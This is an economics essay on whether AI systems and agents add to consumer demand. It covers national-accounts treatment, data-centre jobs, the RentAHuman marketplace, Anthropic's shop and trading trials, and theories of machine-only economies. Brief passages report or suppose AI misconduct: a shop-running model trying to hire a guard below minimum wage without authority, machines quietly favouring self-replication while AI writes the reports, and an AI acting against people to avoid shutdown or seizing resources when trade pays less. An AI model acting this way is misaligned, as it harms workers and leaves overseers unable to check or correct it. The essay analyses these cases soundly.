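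Suppose a household pays $20 a month for an AI service, and the data centre spends $4 of that on electricity. Final demand is $20, which already includes the $4. The power company's staff earn part of the $4, but that income comes from derived demand and would stop if the household cancelled. If an accounting firm buys the service instead, the $20 is an intermediate purchase, and final demand arises only when the firm's clients buy something for themselves.

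The data centre's buildings and chips, however, count as investment, and so does a trained model, like other software. The electricity used to train the model is still an intermediate input. The company builds the model in the hope of attracting customers, but the finished model adds to final demand before it has any.

Hadfield and Koh call an agent that shops for people a "proxy consumer". If a family gives such an agent $200 a week for groceries, the food is the family's consumption whether a parent or the agent picks it.

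The agent can still misjudge what the family wants, for example by buying $10 of oat milk when they would have preferred cheese. If thousands of agents make unrelated mistakes in a large market, the errors cancel out and the price of cheese hardly moves. If they all favour one online shop, or a seller has found a way to manipulate them, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices push prices down so far that consumers end up better off. In all these cases the agent changes what the family's $200 buys, but doesn't add another $200 of spending.

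Suppose an AI agent pays a courier $30 to deliver a birthday present and charges its client $40. The client is the consumer, because the client could cancel the errand and keep the $40. This holds even though the courier may never deal with a human and the AI may look like an employer. The whole $40 is the client's consumption, of which $30 becomes the courier's income and $10 goes to whoever runs the agent. If the client were a law firm sending documents to a court, the $40 would be an intermediate purchase.

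Agents could still bring people more work. A client who would never have spent an hour finding a courier may pay $40 for an agent to do it. But the client would otherwise have spent that money on something else or saved it, so someone else may lose the income that the courier gains.

If an AI system runs a company that makes $50 million in profit and spends it all on chips and buildings, then under the System of National Accounts (SNA) the whole $50 million is saving and the purchases are investment. These purchases add to final demand that year, although no shareholder has consumed anything.

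Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, defines real GDP, leaving aside government and foreign trade, as what real consumption would be if nobody saved. On that definition, the chips stand for $50 million of consumption that the shareholders gave up, which makes sense if they could have voted for a dividend but less sense if they have no say. Korinek suggested that large technology companies may be forerunners of intelligent machines in this respect, because they absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have very little control.

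Investment of this kind can grow much faster than consumption. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe machines that build machines. If K is the number of machines, it changes each year by

sAK − dK

where A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, s is the share of that capacity that goes into building more of them, and d is the share that wears out. With A at 0.5, s at 0.8 and d at 0.1, 1,000 machines become 1,300 after a year. But if making consumer goods takes machines and people together, and neither can easily replace the other, a shortage of human work will still hold consumption back.

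**An AI with its own money.** Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign liability for what an AI agent does. The first makes a registered person or organisation liable for each agent's actions. The second makes the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets in its own name that a court can seize to pay damages. These assets would work more like a deposit than a salary, since an AI could hold $10,000 to cover lawsuits without buying anything.

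Suppose the AI system can also spend money. If it sells translations and uses the proceeds to rent the computing it needs to keep translating, it is a very small company and its purchases are intermediate, like the baker's breakfast. In Korinek's description, they would simply be absorption. But if it pays a string quartet $500 to play for it, which nobody asked it to do and which won't help it sell anything, it passes all three tests.

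The national accounts have no category for such a consumer. If statisticians classed the AI as a corporation, they would treat the concert as an intermediate purchase. It would add $500 to the musicians' income and take $500 off the AI's profit, so GDP would not rise. If a household had paid for the same concert, GDP would have risen by $500, though the musicians would have been no better off.

Musicians paid by an AI don't need to know whether it enjoyed the music. It matters more whether the AI really controls the money. If its developer can empty the account, the AI spends only with the developer's permission. The wants behind the purchase are also partly the developer's if it trained the AI to favour certain sellers.

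If a company pays $1 billion for a space probe that will mine asteroids and build copies of itself, the $1 billion is investment, and it pays the people who design, build and launch the probe. If the number of probes then doubles every year, there will be 1,024 after ten years. Whether the copies belong in GDP depends on what else the probes could have made.

In Trammell's account, the growth of real consumption is

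g = Σ σ_i g_i

where g_i is the growth in the quantity of each good and σ_i is its share of consumer spending. If food takes 20% of spending and its quantity grows by 1%, it adds 0.2% to real consumption. Consumers spend nothing on probes, so probes add nothing, however fast they multiply.

GDP also includes what people save, and Trammell counts robots that build more robots when they could have built things for people to consume. By that reasoning, the probes' copies of themselves count toward GDP if the probes could have sent metal back to Earth but their owner chose to make more probes instead. The copies don't count if the probes can make only more probes and nothing ever comes back, because the owner gives up no consumption by letting them multiply.

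Trammell told Epoch AI that once machines do every step in making a product, from the raw materials up, production would continue even if everyone on Earth died. The probes would be an example. Nobody on Earth would earn anything from the 1,023 copies unless the owner found a use for them or a buyer.

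## What AI systems and the firms behind them buy from people today

AI companies need people to build and run data centres. They pay for electricians to wire the buildings, technicians to look after the servers, and workers to string the power lines. They also pay their own engineers and people who supply training data. AI agents have begun to hire people and buy things too, but on a far smaller scale.

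### Building and powering data centres

Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank's estimate was 212,000 at the start of June.

The figure of 319,000 is an estimate of jobs above the general construction trend, not a count of people on building sites. Suppose firms in one of these trades employed 1,000 people in 2022, and construction employment in general then grew by 5%. At that rate, the firms would have grown to 1,050 employees. If they employ 1,200, the estimate includes the extra 150 jobs. Some of those 150 people may have worked on hospitals rather than data centres, and others would have found different building work if nobody had ordered a data centre.

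If each job cost an employer $100,000 a year (a round number, not Goldman's), 319,000 jobs would bring workers about $32 billion a year. American investment in AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Builders' pay is therefore small compared with what companies spend on the hardware inside the buildings.

Some of the money spent on hardware goes to American factories. In November 2026, total US employment fell slightly, but manufacturers of fabricated metals, computers and electronics added a combined 6,500 jobs, and specialist contractors working on non-residential buildings added 8,800.

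Far fewer people work in a data centre once it is running. Most are server technicians, cooling engineers, and security and maintenance staff. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, that the boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent jobs in operations, or nearly seven temporary jobs for each permanent one. The 4.7 million is a projection for the whole boom, so it isn't comparable with Goldman's estimate of how far employment has already risen above trend.

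Power supply also needs workers, and Goldman Sachs expects the United States to need roughly 500,000 more of them by 2030 to meet growing demand. Some of these jobs are safer than those on data-centre sites, because not all of that demand comes from AI and a data centre's power line can serve other customers if the data centre closes.

### Where a dollar of AI investment goes

Wages build up along a server's supply chain as they did for the bakery's bread. Suppose every firm in a supply chain spends 20% of its revenue on wages and 60% on suppliers, and the remaining 20% goes to owners, lenders and landlords. From a dollar spent on a server, the server's maker pays 20 cents in wages and 60 cents to suppliers. The suppliers pay 12 cents in wages and 36 cents to their own suppliers, who pay 7.2 cents in wages, and so on. If w is the share of revenue that goes to wages and m the share that goes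 to suppliers, total wages per dollar are

w + wm + wm² + … = w / (1 − m) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

Half of the dollar becomes wages, although no firm spends more than a fifth of its revenue on staff.

These invented percentages match Trammell's figure of about 50% for capital's share in American computers and electronics. He gave the figure in his conversation with Patel and called it very stable, but did not explain how he calculated it. His essay for the research group Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), discusses a study by the economist Hubmer of 362 kinds of goods and the labour in their supply chains, but doesn't repeat the 50% figure. The figure is best treated as a rough average for the industry.

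Less than that probably goes to wages when the purchase is an AI server, because so much of the price is profit for the company that designed the chip. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) uses a simplified example in which the owner of a data centre pays $50,000 for a chip installed in a server. Nvidia, which designed the chip, keeps $30,000, or 60 cents of each dollar. Contractors such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC get $10,000 for making the chip, and the server maker gets the other $10,000.

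Suppose half of what the contractors and server makers receive becomes wages, in line with Trammell's average, but Nvidia pays only a fifth of its share to employees. Wages then come to 32 cents of the dollar, with 20 cents from the contractors and server makers and 12 cents from Nvidia. The one-fifth is a guess, but Nvidia's profits are large, at around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026.

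Many of the people who earn these wages live outside the United States. American companies invest about $400 billion a year in computers and related equipment, and net imports of it are nearly as large. TSMC now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but crucial packaging steps still happen abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

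Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) pointed out that imports also make the boom add less to GDP than the headline spending suggests. Epoch AI found a further reason. In its example, statisticians add the $50,000 that a data centre's owner spends on an Nvidia chip and subtract a $50,000 import. They should also add a $30,000 export for Nvidia's contribution, but they don't, because Nvidia sells the chip abroad before it reaches the United States. The purchase therefore adds nothing to American GDP as measured by spending, although the money that Nvidia's engineers and shareholders receive does appear in gross domestic income.

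### People who supply data

AI developers pay people to write example answers, judge which of two answers is better and check a model's work for mistakes. Robotics companies now also buy footage of people at work, because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet. A staffing app better known for supplying line cooks pays people to wear a camera and film themselves at work, according to *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026).

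A restaurant has to pay a dishwasher for every shift, but a robotics company can reuse footage it has already paid for. If 1,000 people each film ten hours of chores at a hypothetical $20 an hour, they earn $200,000 in total. The company can train any number of robots on those 10,000 hours. It has reason to buy more footage only while the robots still fail at tasks that new footage could teach them.

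### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers, post tasks and pay through escrow, which holds the money until the worker finishes. Semafor reported that jobs on offer included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

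The agent that hires a worker usually works for a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). As with the birthday courier's errand, an agent found the worker who delivered beer to the convention, but people there wanted the beer.

So far the marketplace has attracted many more workers than jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, which had drawn 50,953 applications. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid under $10. Only 37 tasks were marked "completed", and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling them.

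About a third of the tasks, 99 of them, were posted through channels built for software. The number posted by AI agents might be higher or lower, because a person could have used those channels and an agent could have used the ordinary website.

Semafor's count of more than 11,000 job ads may also overstate the number of separate tasks. RentAHuman's homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties" on the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, which is exactly the number of places for workers in the 303 tasks. A task that asks 500 people to follow a social media account adds 500 to such a count.

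One of the two researchers applied for a task of that kind, followed the account and sent a screenshot, but never received any money. A reporter apparently earned nothing either, going by the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026). These accounts all date from the site's first weeks, and business may have improved since. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't show how many people find work.

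The company expects AI to create demand for more human work, according to the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups. RentAHuman has used its marketplace to collect data for AI and robotics companies and to help an AI system manage a laundromat. Its founder reported 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks of opening, or 4 cents per user per month. That is the platform's revenue, not the workers' pay, but it suggests there was little business for so many people.

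### Trials of AI shopkeepers and traders

The AI company Anthropic has let its Claude models run a shop and trade on behalf of its staff. In the first trial, *Project Vend*, a model managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The experimenters gave it an opening balance and told it to make a profit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, acted as the wholesaler and charged the shop by the hour for restocking.

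The shop lost money. The model gave discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Newer models did better in the next phase, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The model could research suppliers online but couldn't pay them, so a person had to check each purchase. It also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

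Anthropic's staff were the shop's main customers and its only regular source of income. If they had stopped buying snacks, the shop would soon have run out of money to restock.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used AI agents to represent both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent then bargained with the others for a week. The agents could make deals without anyone's approval, and they made 186, worth just over $4,000 in total.

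Anthropic gave each participant a $100 budget, which it paid as a gift card after adding their sales and subtracting their purchases. Someone who bought a bicycle for $65 and sold books for $20 would receive $55. Payments between employees cancel out, so the budgets cost Anthropic $6,900 in total, however much the agents traded. Employees mostly sold things they already owned, and selling a used snowboard creates no work for people who make snowboards.

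Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which a weaker model represented some people. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was. The extra $27 would have come from the buyer, so better bargaining moved money between people without adding to the total. People represented by the weaker model generally didn't notice that they had done worse.

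One Anthropic employee told her AI agent to buy itself a gift for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls and offered $3, and the company now keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf. Although the agent chose the gift for itself, the employee set the limit and could have kept the money by not giving the instruction.

Both trials used models from 2025, and current ones are much more capable. A better model running a shop would waste less of its customers' money, but it would still depend on customers.

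### What could end the spending

All of this is derived demand, even the investment in data centres, since investors pay for them in the expectation of customers.

| Paid work | Whose demand it depends on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Investors who expect more AI customers | Enough capacity, local opposition or robots that can build |
| Making chips and equipment | The same investors | A fall in orders or fully automated factories |
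| Running data centres and supplying power | Current AI customers | Loss of customers or robots that can do maintenance |
| Developing AI | Investors and customers | AI that can do the research |
| Supplying training data | Developers who expect customers | Models that need no human data |
| Running errands for agents | The agents' clients | Robots that can run errands |

Construction work could end first, even if AI remains widely used. Suppose a company has ten data centres and must build two more each year to meet growing demand. If each takes 1,000 people a year to build, the company keeps 2,000 builders employed. If customers' use of AI then levels off at a record high, the company needs no new data centres. The 2,000 builders have to find other work, while the people who run the existing sites keep their jobs. Chipmakers would still sell replacements, but fewer chips overall.

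Companies still appear to need more computing capacity. Patel noted that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are available and the world has far more computing power. Voters may slow data centre construction before weaker demand does. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 midterm elections went against development.

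Paid data work could shrink even while AI companies grow. A model can practise mathematics against a program that checks proofs, and a robot can practise some movements in a simulation. Skills learned this way need fewer people to demonstrate them. People might still have to judge whether an answer is tactful or a meal tastes good, since those judgements depend on what people like.

Robots that can build would affect several rows of the table at once. In the example where half of each dollar becomes wages, replacing the server maker's entire staff removes 20 cents of wages, but the suppliers and their suppliers still pay 30 cents. Those 30 cents disappear only if machines also take over every earlier step, including mining the metals and building the factories. Trammell says no product has reached that point. He expects some will once machines can match everything human bodies and minds can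 do, unless buyers care about having people deep in the supply chain. A diner may pay extra for a human waiter, but a data centre's owner has little reason to pay extra for a server assembled by people.

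## Whether machines could own, spend and produce for one another

If machines made every part of a server, from the ore up, the only people left in the business would be its owners and customers. A machine-only economy would have no human workers or final consumers, and automated producers would buy from and sell to one another. Economists were arguing before computers existed about whether production has to end in something a person consumes. A common objection to a machine-only economy is that it does, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to pay for what is produced.

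### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, argued in a 1901 book on commercial crises, published in German, that replacing workers with machines changes the kind of goods bought but not total demand. In his account, a worker who loses a job to a machine buys less bread, but the factory buys the machine and the fuel and lubricating oil to run it. He therefore disagreed with the many socialists of the time who believed that crises happened because workers were too poor to buy everything they made.

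He took this to its limit in a passage that the Bolshevik economist Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quoted at length to attack it. Suppose machines replace every worker but one, who runs all the machinery. The working class disappears, and the owners still sell everything. If the owners want to consume less, their factories make fewer consumer goods and more coal and iron, which are used to produce still more coal and iron. This continues until the minerals run out.

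Tugan-Baranovsky called the disappearance of the workers a "wholly arbitrary and unreal assumption", according to the American Marxist Sweezy (1970) in *The Theory of Capitalist Development*, and used it only to show that his theory held even in an extreme case. He believed that if industries grow in the right proportions, no fall in consumption can leave goods unsold. In his view, crises happen when the proportions are wrong, for example when more iron is produced than the other industries can use. *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* (2007) connects this theory with the later economics of John Maynard Keynes, because the theory implies that rising investment can always make up for missing consumers.

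Some economists with no interest in Marx made similar points in passing. Sweezy found that J. B. Clark had imagined capitalists who save everything above a fixed amount and build "more mills that should make more mills for ever". Clark thought this would cause no glut, though he too called the case unreal. Frank Knight wrote in 1936 that a population that decided to save its whole income could put all its productive capacity into new capital goods.

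### What the critics said

According to Sweezy, Marxists unanimously rejected the theory. Karl Kautsky, then the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, reviewed the book the following year in *Theories of Crises* (1902). He replied that a capitalist may treat people and machines alike, but that society is still made up of people and production is for human consumption. This reply restates the disputed claim more than it argues for it.

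He had a better argument in *Finance-Capital and Crises* (1911), which uses Karl Marx's numerical model of a growing economy. One group of industries makes means of production, such as machines and raw materials, and the other makes consumer goods. As the first group's yearly output rises from 6,000 to 9,662 over five rounds of growth, the second group's has to rise from 3,000 to 4,686 to keep the economy in balance. But consumption has to grow only because the model assumes that each group spends a fixed amount on wages for every unit it spends on machines and materials. Under that assumption, more machines always bring more workers who need food and clothes.

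Kautsky also explained why machine-making can look independent of consumers when it isn't. Peasants used to grow flax, make linen and wear it themselves. By his time, hundreds of firms might have a part in making one shirt, including firms that made rails and steam engines. Someone looking only at the steam engines might not see that their sales depended on people buying shirts. This described industry in 1900 well, but it doesn't rule out an economy in which machines are built for some purpose other than supplying people with goods.

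In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg asked who benefits from production if the coal industry grows to supply the iron industry, which grows to supply the machine industry. She called this a "merry-go-round in thin air". She also complained that Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a set of sums, which he could continue for as long as the ink and paper lasted. Sweezy agreed that the proof was circular, because the sums assume that supply equals demand, which is what they were meant to prove.

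Luxemburg's complaint about the proof is fair, but when she asks who benefits, she is asking about motive, and Marx had already suggested an answer. Sweezy quotes him comparing the industrial capitalist to a miser who builds factories instead of hoarding gold. An owner like that might keep an ironworks growing because he wants it to grow.

Bukharin's more practical objection was that machines have particular uses. If textile mills order more looms, more cloth will reach the shops, and if nobody buys it, the mills will stop ordering looms. The loom makers then cancel their orders for iron, the ironworks cancels its orders for coal, and everything is in surplus at once. Bukharin thought an economy that made coal and iron only for each other would be as pointless as ordering a man to spit at the ceiling all day, but he accepted that it could not suffer such a general glut, because too much iron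 would mean too little coal.

Chip factories that supply data centres are in the same position as the loom makers, unless machines come to want chips for their own purposes.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann described the closed circle mathematically in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, first published in German in 1937. In his model, producers make goods mainly from other goods, and two goods may each be used to make the other. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. It treats workers' food as an input, like fodder for horses, and producers reinvest everything beyond such necessities.

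In an example with two goods and invented numbers, an automated mine and an automated ironworks start the year with 120 tonnes of coal and 80 tonnes of iron between them, and use up all of it. Coal sells for $2 a tonne and iron for $3.

| | Coal used | Iron used | Output | Cost of inputs | Value of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 30 t | 60 t | 150 t of coal | $240 | $300 |
| Ironworks | 90 t | 20 t | 100 t of iron | $240 | $300 |
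| Total | 120 t | 80 t | | $480 | $600 |

Both firms make a profit of 25%. To grow by 25% the next year, the mine needs 37.5 tonnes of coal and 75 of iron. It keeps 37.5 tonnes of its own coal, sells the other 112.5 for $225, and spends the $225 on 75 tonnes of iron. The ironworks needs those 112.5 tonnes of coal and has 75 tonnes of iron to sell after keeping 25, so nothing goes unsold. If both keep growing at this rate, their output will be more than nine times as large after ten years.

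For any number of goods, the two conditions are

(1 + g) A z ≤ B z

p B ≤ (1 + r) p A

where z is how much producers use each process, A lists the inputs and B the outputs of each process, p is the prices, g is the growth rate and r is the rate of profit. The first condition means that this year's output of every good must be enough for next year's larger inputs. The second means that no process earns more than the going rate of profit. Von Neumann proved that the highest possible growth rate equals the lowest rate of profit that meets the second condition. In the example, both are 25%.

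This economy has a gross domestic product (GDP) even though it has no consumers. Subtracting the $480 of inputs from the $600 of output leaves a GDP of $120, all of it profit. The two firms put all the profit into larger stocks of coal and iron, which count as investment. GDP grows by a quarter every year, while wages and consumption are zero.

The economist Michio Morishima added people to the model in 1960, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*. His workers spend all their wages, and his capitalists spend part of their profits. If the mine paid wages of 10 cents for each tonne of coal, and the ironworks 15 cents for each tonne of iron, their rate of profit would drop from 25% to about 18%. If the owners then spent half the profit on themselves, growth would roughly halve. In this kind of model, people's consumption slows the economy rather than keeping it going.

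However, the model assumes that the firms always reinvest what they save, that they expand in the right proportions, and that minerals never run out. It shows that production without consumers is not a contradiction, but it does not show whether firms that lose their human customers would find machine customers to replace them.

### Companies without people

Korinek said in an article from the Darden School of Business that "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible". The article does not prove this, but the claim is consistent with the equation in which people and machines together use everything the economy produces. If machines can do all the work, the equation can still balance when people's share is zero. Korinek presented this as a danger to people, who would end up competing with machines for scarce resources.

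The blogger Scott Alexander described how such an economy might come about in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys the car to take a child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each change raises profits. It then sells its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and borrows from automated banks that lend only to grow. If every company did the same, the economy could open mines and build railways without any people, which Alexander thought would be efficient but utterly pointless.

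A company's owners gain when robots replace its workers, and they may gain when software replaces its chief executive, but they don't gain by replacing themselves. For machines to produce only for one another, something else would have to remove the owners, or the owners would have to want nothing from the company except growth.

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The pseudonymous writer argues that demand has no value in itself, disputing the common claim that companies will have to give the public money to buy their products once AI has taken the jobs. Lions would gladly take a farmer's food, but the farmer doesn't feed them to keep the farm in business, because they give little in return. AI companies can pay one another in useful goods. If this economy must have an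 ultimate purpose, it can be growth, with each company using resources to produce and sell goods and acquire more land.

The point about the lions is correct but incomplete. A company that gives away $100 and gets it back as sales has lost whatever the goods cost to make. But cousin_it's alternative also needs customers, and they have to be machines with something to offer. Most companies today are more like Bukharin's loom makers. A supermarket chain whose customers have no money can't sell its breakfast cereal to an ironworks, so it would have to close or use its land and trucks for something else. The economy could adjust, even if the supermarket's shareholders and staff were ruined.

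According to cousin_it, it would make little difference if a small group of people remained in charge of some companies, because competition would force those companies to behave like fully automated ones. Everyone else would be in the position of the native creatures in *Factorio*, a video game about building factories. If a creature offers twigs for the local water, the factory's owner refuses, because other companies will pay more for what the water can produce.

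### Do the biggest savers end up with everything?

The claim about competition is a form of selection argument, which Patel, Imas and Trammell discussed in much more detail. Patel began by arguing that companies that grow will become more common, and that a company that likes to spend money on human-provided goods probably won't accumulate the most. Trammell put the argument in terms of saving. Suppose one rich person soon has enough of everything machines can make, while another wants to explore the universe and never has enough. If both behave rationally, the second will save more and in the long run own most of the wealth, so the economy will mostly produce what that person wants.

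Two people each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year. One spends half of each year's return, and the other reinvests all of it. After 50 years, the first has about $11.5 million and the second has about $117 million, or 91% of their combined wealth. After a century, the second has 99%.

The spender still gets richer, though. She can spend $50,000 in the first year and more than $570,000 after 50 years. If she spends it all on people's work, those people's incomes rise more than elevenfold, while their share of total income keeps shrinking. They could still suffer if the saver bid up the price of the land and energy they need to live.

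Selection against modest spending is also slow. In the coal and iron economy, with no wages to pay, an owner who spends 5% of profits grows by 23.75% a year instead of 25%. After a century of this, her firm would still be more than a third as large as one that had never paid its owner anything. So competition doesn't force companies to behave identically unless the larger ones can take the smaller ones' property. (cousin_it expects them to use military as well as economic means.)

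Imas doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake. He thought that once people have enough comforts, they usually start to care about status. Great industrialists wanted their peers to admire them, and after making their fortunes they bought things and built libraries. He also expected the reward for saving to fall. Data centres earn high returns now, but if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, another data centre would earn less and the rich would spend more.

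Trammell agreed that returns depend on how they are measured. Suppose one robot can build itself into 100 robots in a year. The owner's wealth grows a hundredfold measured in robots, but if a robot is worth 100 ballet tickets this year and only 2 next year, it only doubles measured in tickets, from 100 to 200. Patel then asked whether one greedy industrialist who always wanted more robots could keep the robots' value up and so reduce labour's share of income, and Trammell said yes.

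Patel's example of such a person was Mark Zuckerberg, who has hired martial arts instructors, and dancers for his wife's birthday. But most of his wealth is in Meta shares, and he would rather let the company build data centres than take the money out and spend it. Trammell added that people may accumulate wealth to gain political or religious influence, which can become an arms race, or to fill the future with happy beings, a goal on which they could always spend more.

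Imas's other reply was that "everybody dies". Patel and Trammell explained that the heirs then usually squander the fortune, or a foundation spends it. One bad inheritance per generation can be enough to cancel the advantage of saving. If the saver's wealth grows by 10% a year, it multiplies more than 17 times in 30 years, but if the heirs then lose three-quarters of it, the family has only about 4.4 times what it began with. Someone who had spent half the return each year, and whose heirs lost nothing, would have 4.3 times.

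This may be why misers haven't taken over the economy so far, but it is a weak safeguard for the future. Patel pointed out that people may live longer or find a way to make a trust keep accumulating after they die. Many heirs once lost their money by backing the wrong companies because it was hard to invest across the whole economy. Index funds have made diversifying easier, though a few private companies now earn a large part of the returns. An AI system does not have to die, leave heirs or care what its neighbours think. When Patel suggested that a handful of exceptional people could be enough if wealth were very concentrated, Imas said he had no answer.

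### If AI systems could own property

So far the owners have been people, or companies that people control. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts too, mainly to prevent conflict with people. If an AI system has goals that people dislike, they have a reason to shut it down, and it has a reason to act against them first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can rely on the other, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Enforceable contracts would let them make many small trades, and each side would then have something to lose by attacking. Contracts would be of little use to an AI that couldn't keep what it earned, so it would need property rights as well.

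Trade gives an AI a reason to stay peaceful only while it gains more from trading with people than it could by seizing resources. In an invented example, suppose an AI could gain $40 million by seizing resources, and trade with people is worth $5 million a year to it. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent income of $5 million a year is worth $50 million, so the AI does better by trading. If machines later learn to do most of what people used to sell, and trade with people is worth only $1 million a year, that income is worth $10 million and the AI does better by seizing the resources.

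Imas said that if an AI had its own welfare and made its own decisions, he had "absolutely no prior that it would prefer to deal with humans". People may prefer human teachers and doctors because of how humans evolved, a history AI systems don't share. An AI might still trade with people to save machine time or get electricity.

Property rights for AI would also take income from the people who own AI systems. Suppose an AI system earns $100,000 a year from translation, and its human owner keeps $70,000 after paying $30,000 for electricity and chips. If the AI could keep the $70,000 instead, its former owner would have that much less to spend. The AI might use the money to rent more computers rather than to hire people, such as a string quartet. Even if some AI systems did hire string quartets, those that spent the money on computers instead would grow faster.

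### Machines that favour machines

Selection could also shift production towards making more machines while people still own everything. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes study this in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, firms that want to maximise profit use AI in production, including the production of more AI. A machine whose program favours making machines can then displace one that does what the firm wants.

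Suppose a site has enough power for 1,000 machines, and 100 wear out each year. These numbers are invented, not Ely and Szentes's. An ordinary machine spends 10% of its time building replacements and 90% making consumer goods. A few machines have a fault that makes them spend 20% of their time building replacements, which have the same fault. If the firm fills vacant places with whatever is in the storeroom, faulty machines will take about twice their share. Ten faulty machines become eleven after a year, and eventually they fill the site. Output of consumer goods has then fallen from 90% of capacity to 80%, and a machine that spends 30% of its time building replacements can begin to displace them.

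The machines in this example have no rights and don't need to want anything. The owner loses money and would scrap the faulty machines if she could identify them. Ely and Szentes therefore stress transparency, meaning how well firms can see what a machine's program will do. A firm that counts its output might notice a drop from 90% to 80%. The drop would be harder to notice if AI systems also decided how many machines the site needed and wrote the reports.

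### Who would have to allow it

The mine and the ironworks can run without consumers, but someone has to own them. At present the owner is a person or an organisation that people control. An economy could therefore have no human consumers only if its owners wanted nothing from it, handed it over or lost control of it.

Shareholders could reinvest all profits indefinitely without any change in the law. But the machines would produce for one another only until the shareholders, or their heirs, decided to spend the profits on themselves. A trust with instructions to keep accumulating would be harder to reverse, although a government could still tax it or change the rules it operates under. For AI systems to own companies outright, legislators would have to recognise them as owners, and somebody would have to sell or give them their first assets. Voters who expected to lose income would have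 a clear reason to object.

An AI that controlled a company's accounts could perhaps get much the same result without legal ownership, if the people nominally in charge could no longer check or overrule it. That would be a failure of control, and von Neumann's equations have no bearing on how likely it is.

Natural resources would keep the machines dependent on people for longer. If landowners charged 10 cents for each tonne of coal and 15 cents for each tonne of iron, they would receive $30 in the first year, and the firms' rate of profit would fall just as it did when they paid wages. The firms could avoid those payments by buying the land, but only if the landowners were willing to sell.

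Far less has to go wrong for an economy to become mostly closed than completely closed. If the owners of the mine and the ironworks took out 5% of their profits, they would have $6 to spend in the first year and about $50 a year after ten years, while the other 95% went into more coal and iron. That $50 could pay for nurses, musicians and cooks, or for yachts built by robots.

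## Whether the output of AI could go unsold

A supermarket chain is in a weaker position than the mine and the ironworks, because it can't sell breakfast cereal to machines. If AI takes over most paid work, many of the chain's customers will have less to spend, and restaurants, airlines and phone makers will face the same problem. Many people conclude that firms won't be able to sell what AI produces and that the economy will shrink. Even if they are wrong about total output because owners buy everything, people who live by working could lose most of their income.

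### A crisis imagined for 2028

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026) brought this argument to a wide audience. The firm, which sells investment research, wrote it as a memo dated June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI agents take over office work, and companies lay people off and spend part of the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and replace more staff to protect their profits. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and American share prices are 38% below their peak.

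Firms usually cut their spending on new technology in a recession, which would slow the spiral. According to the memo, that might not happen with AI, because a firm that is short of money can lower its total costs by spending more on AI and less on employees. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total bill has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

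The memo uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The machines buy none of the discretionary goods, such as lunches and holidays, that the workers bought.
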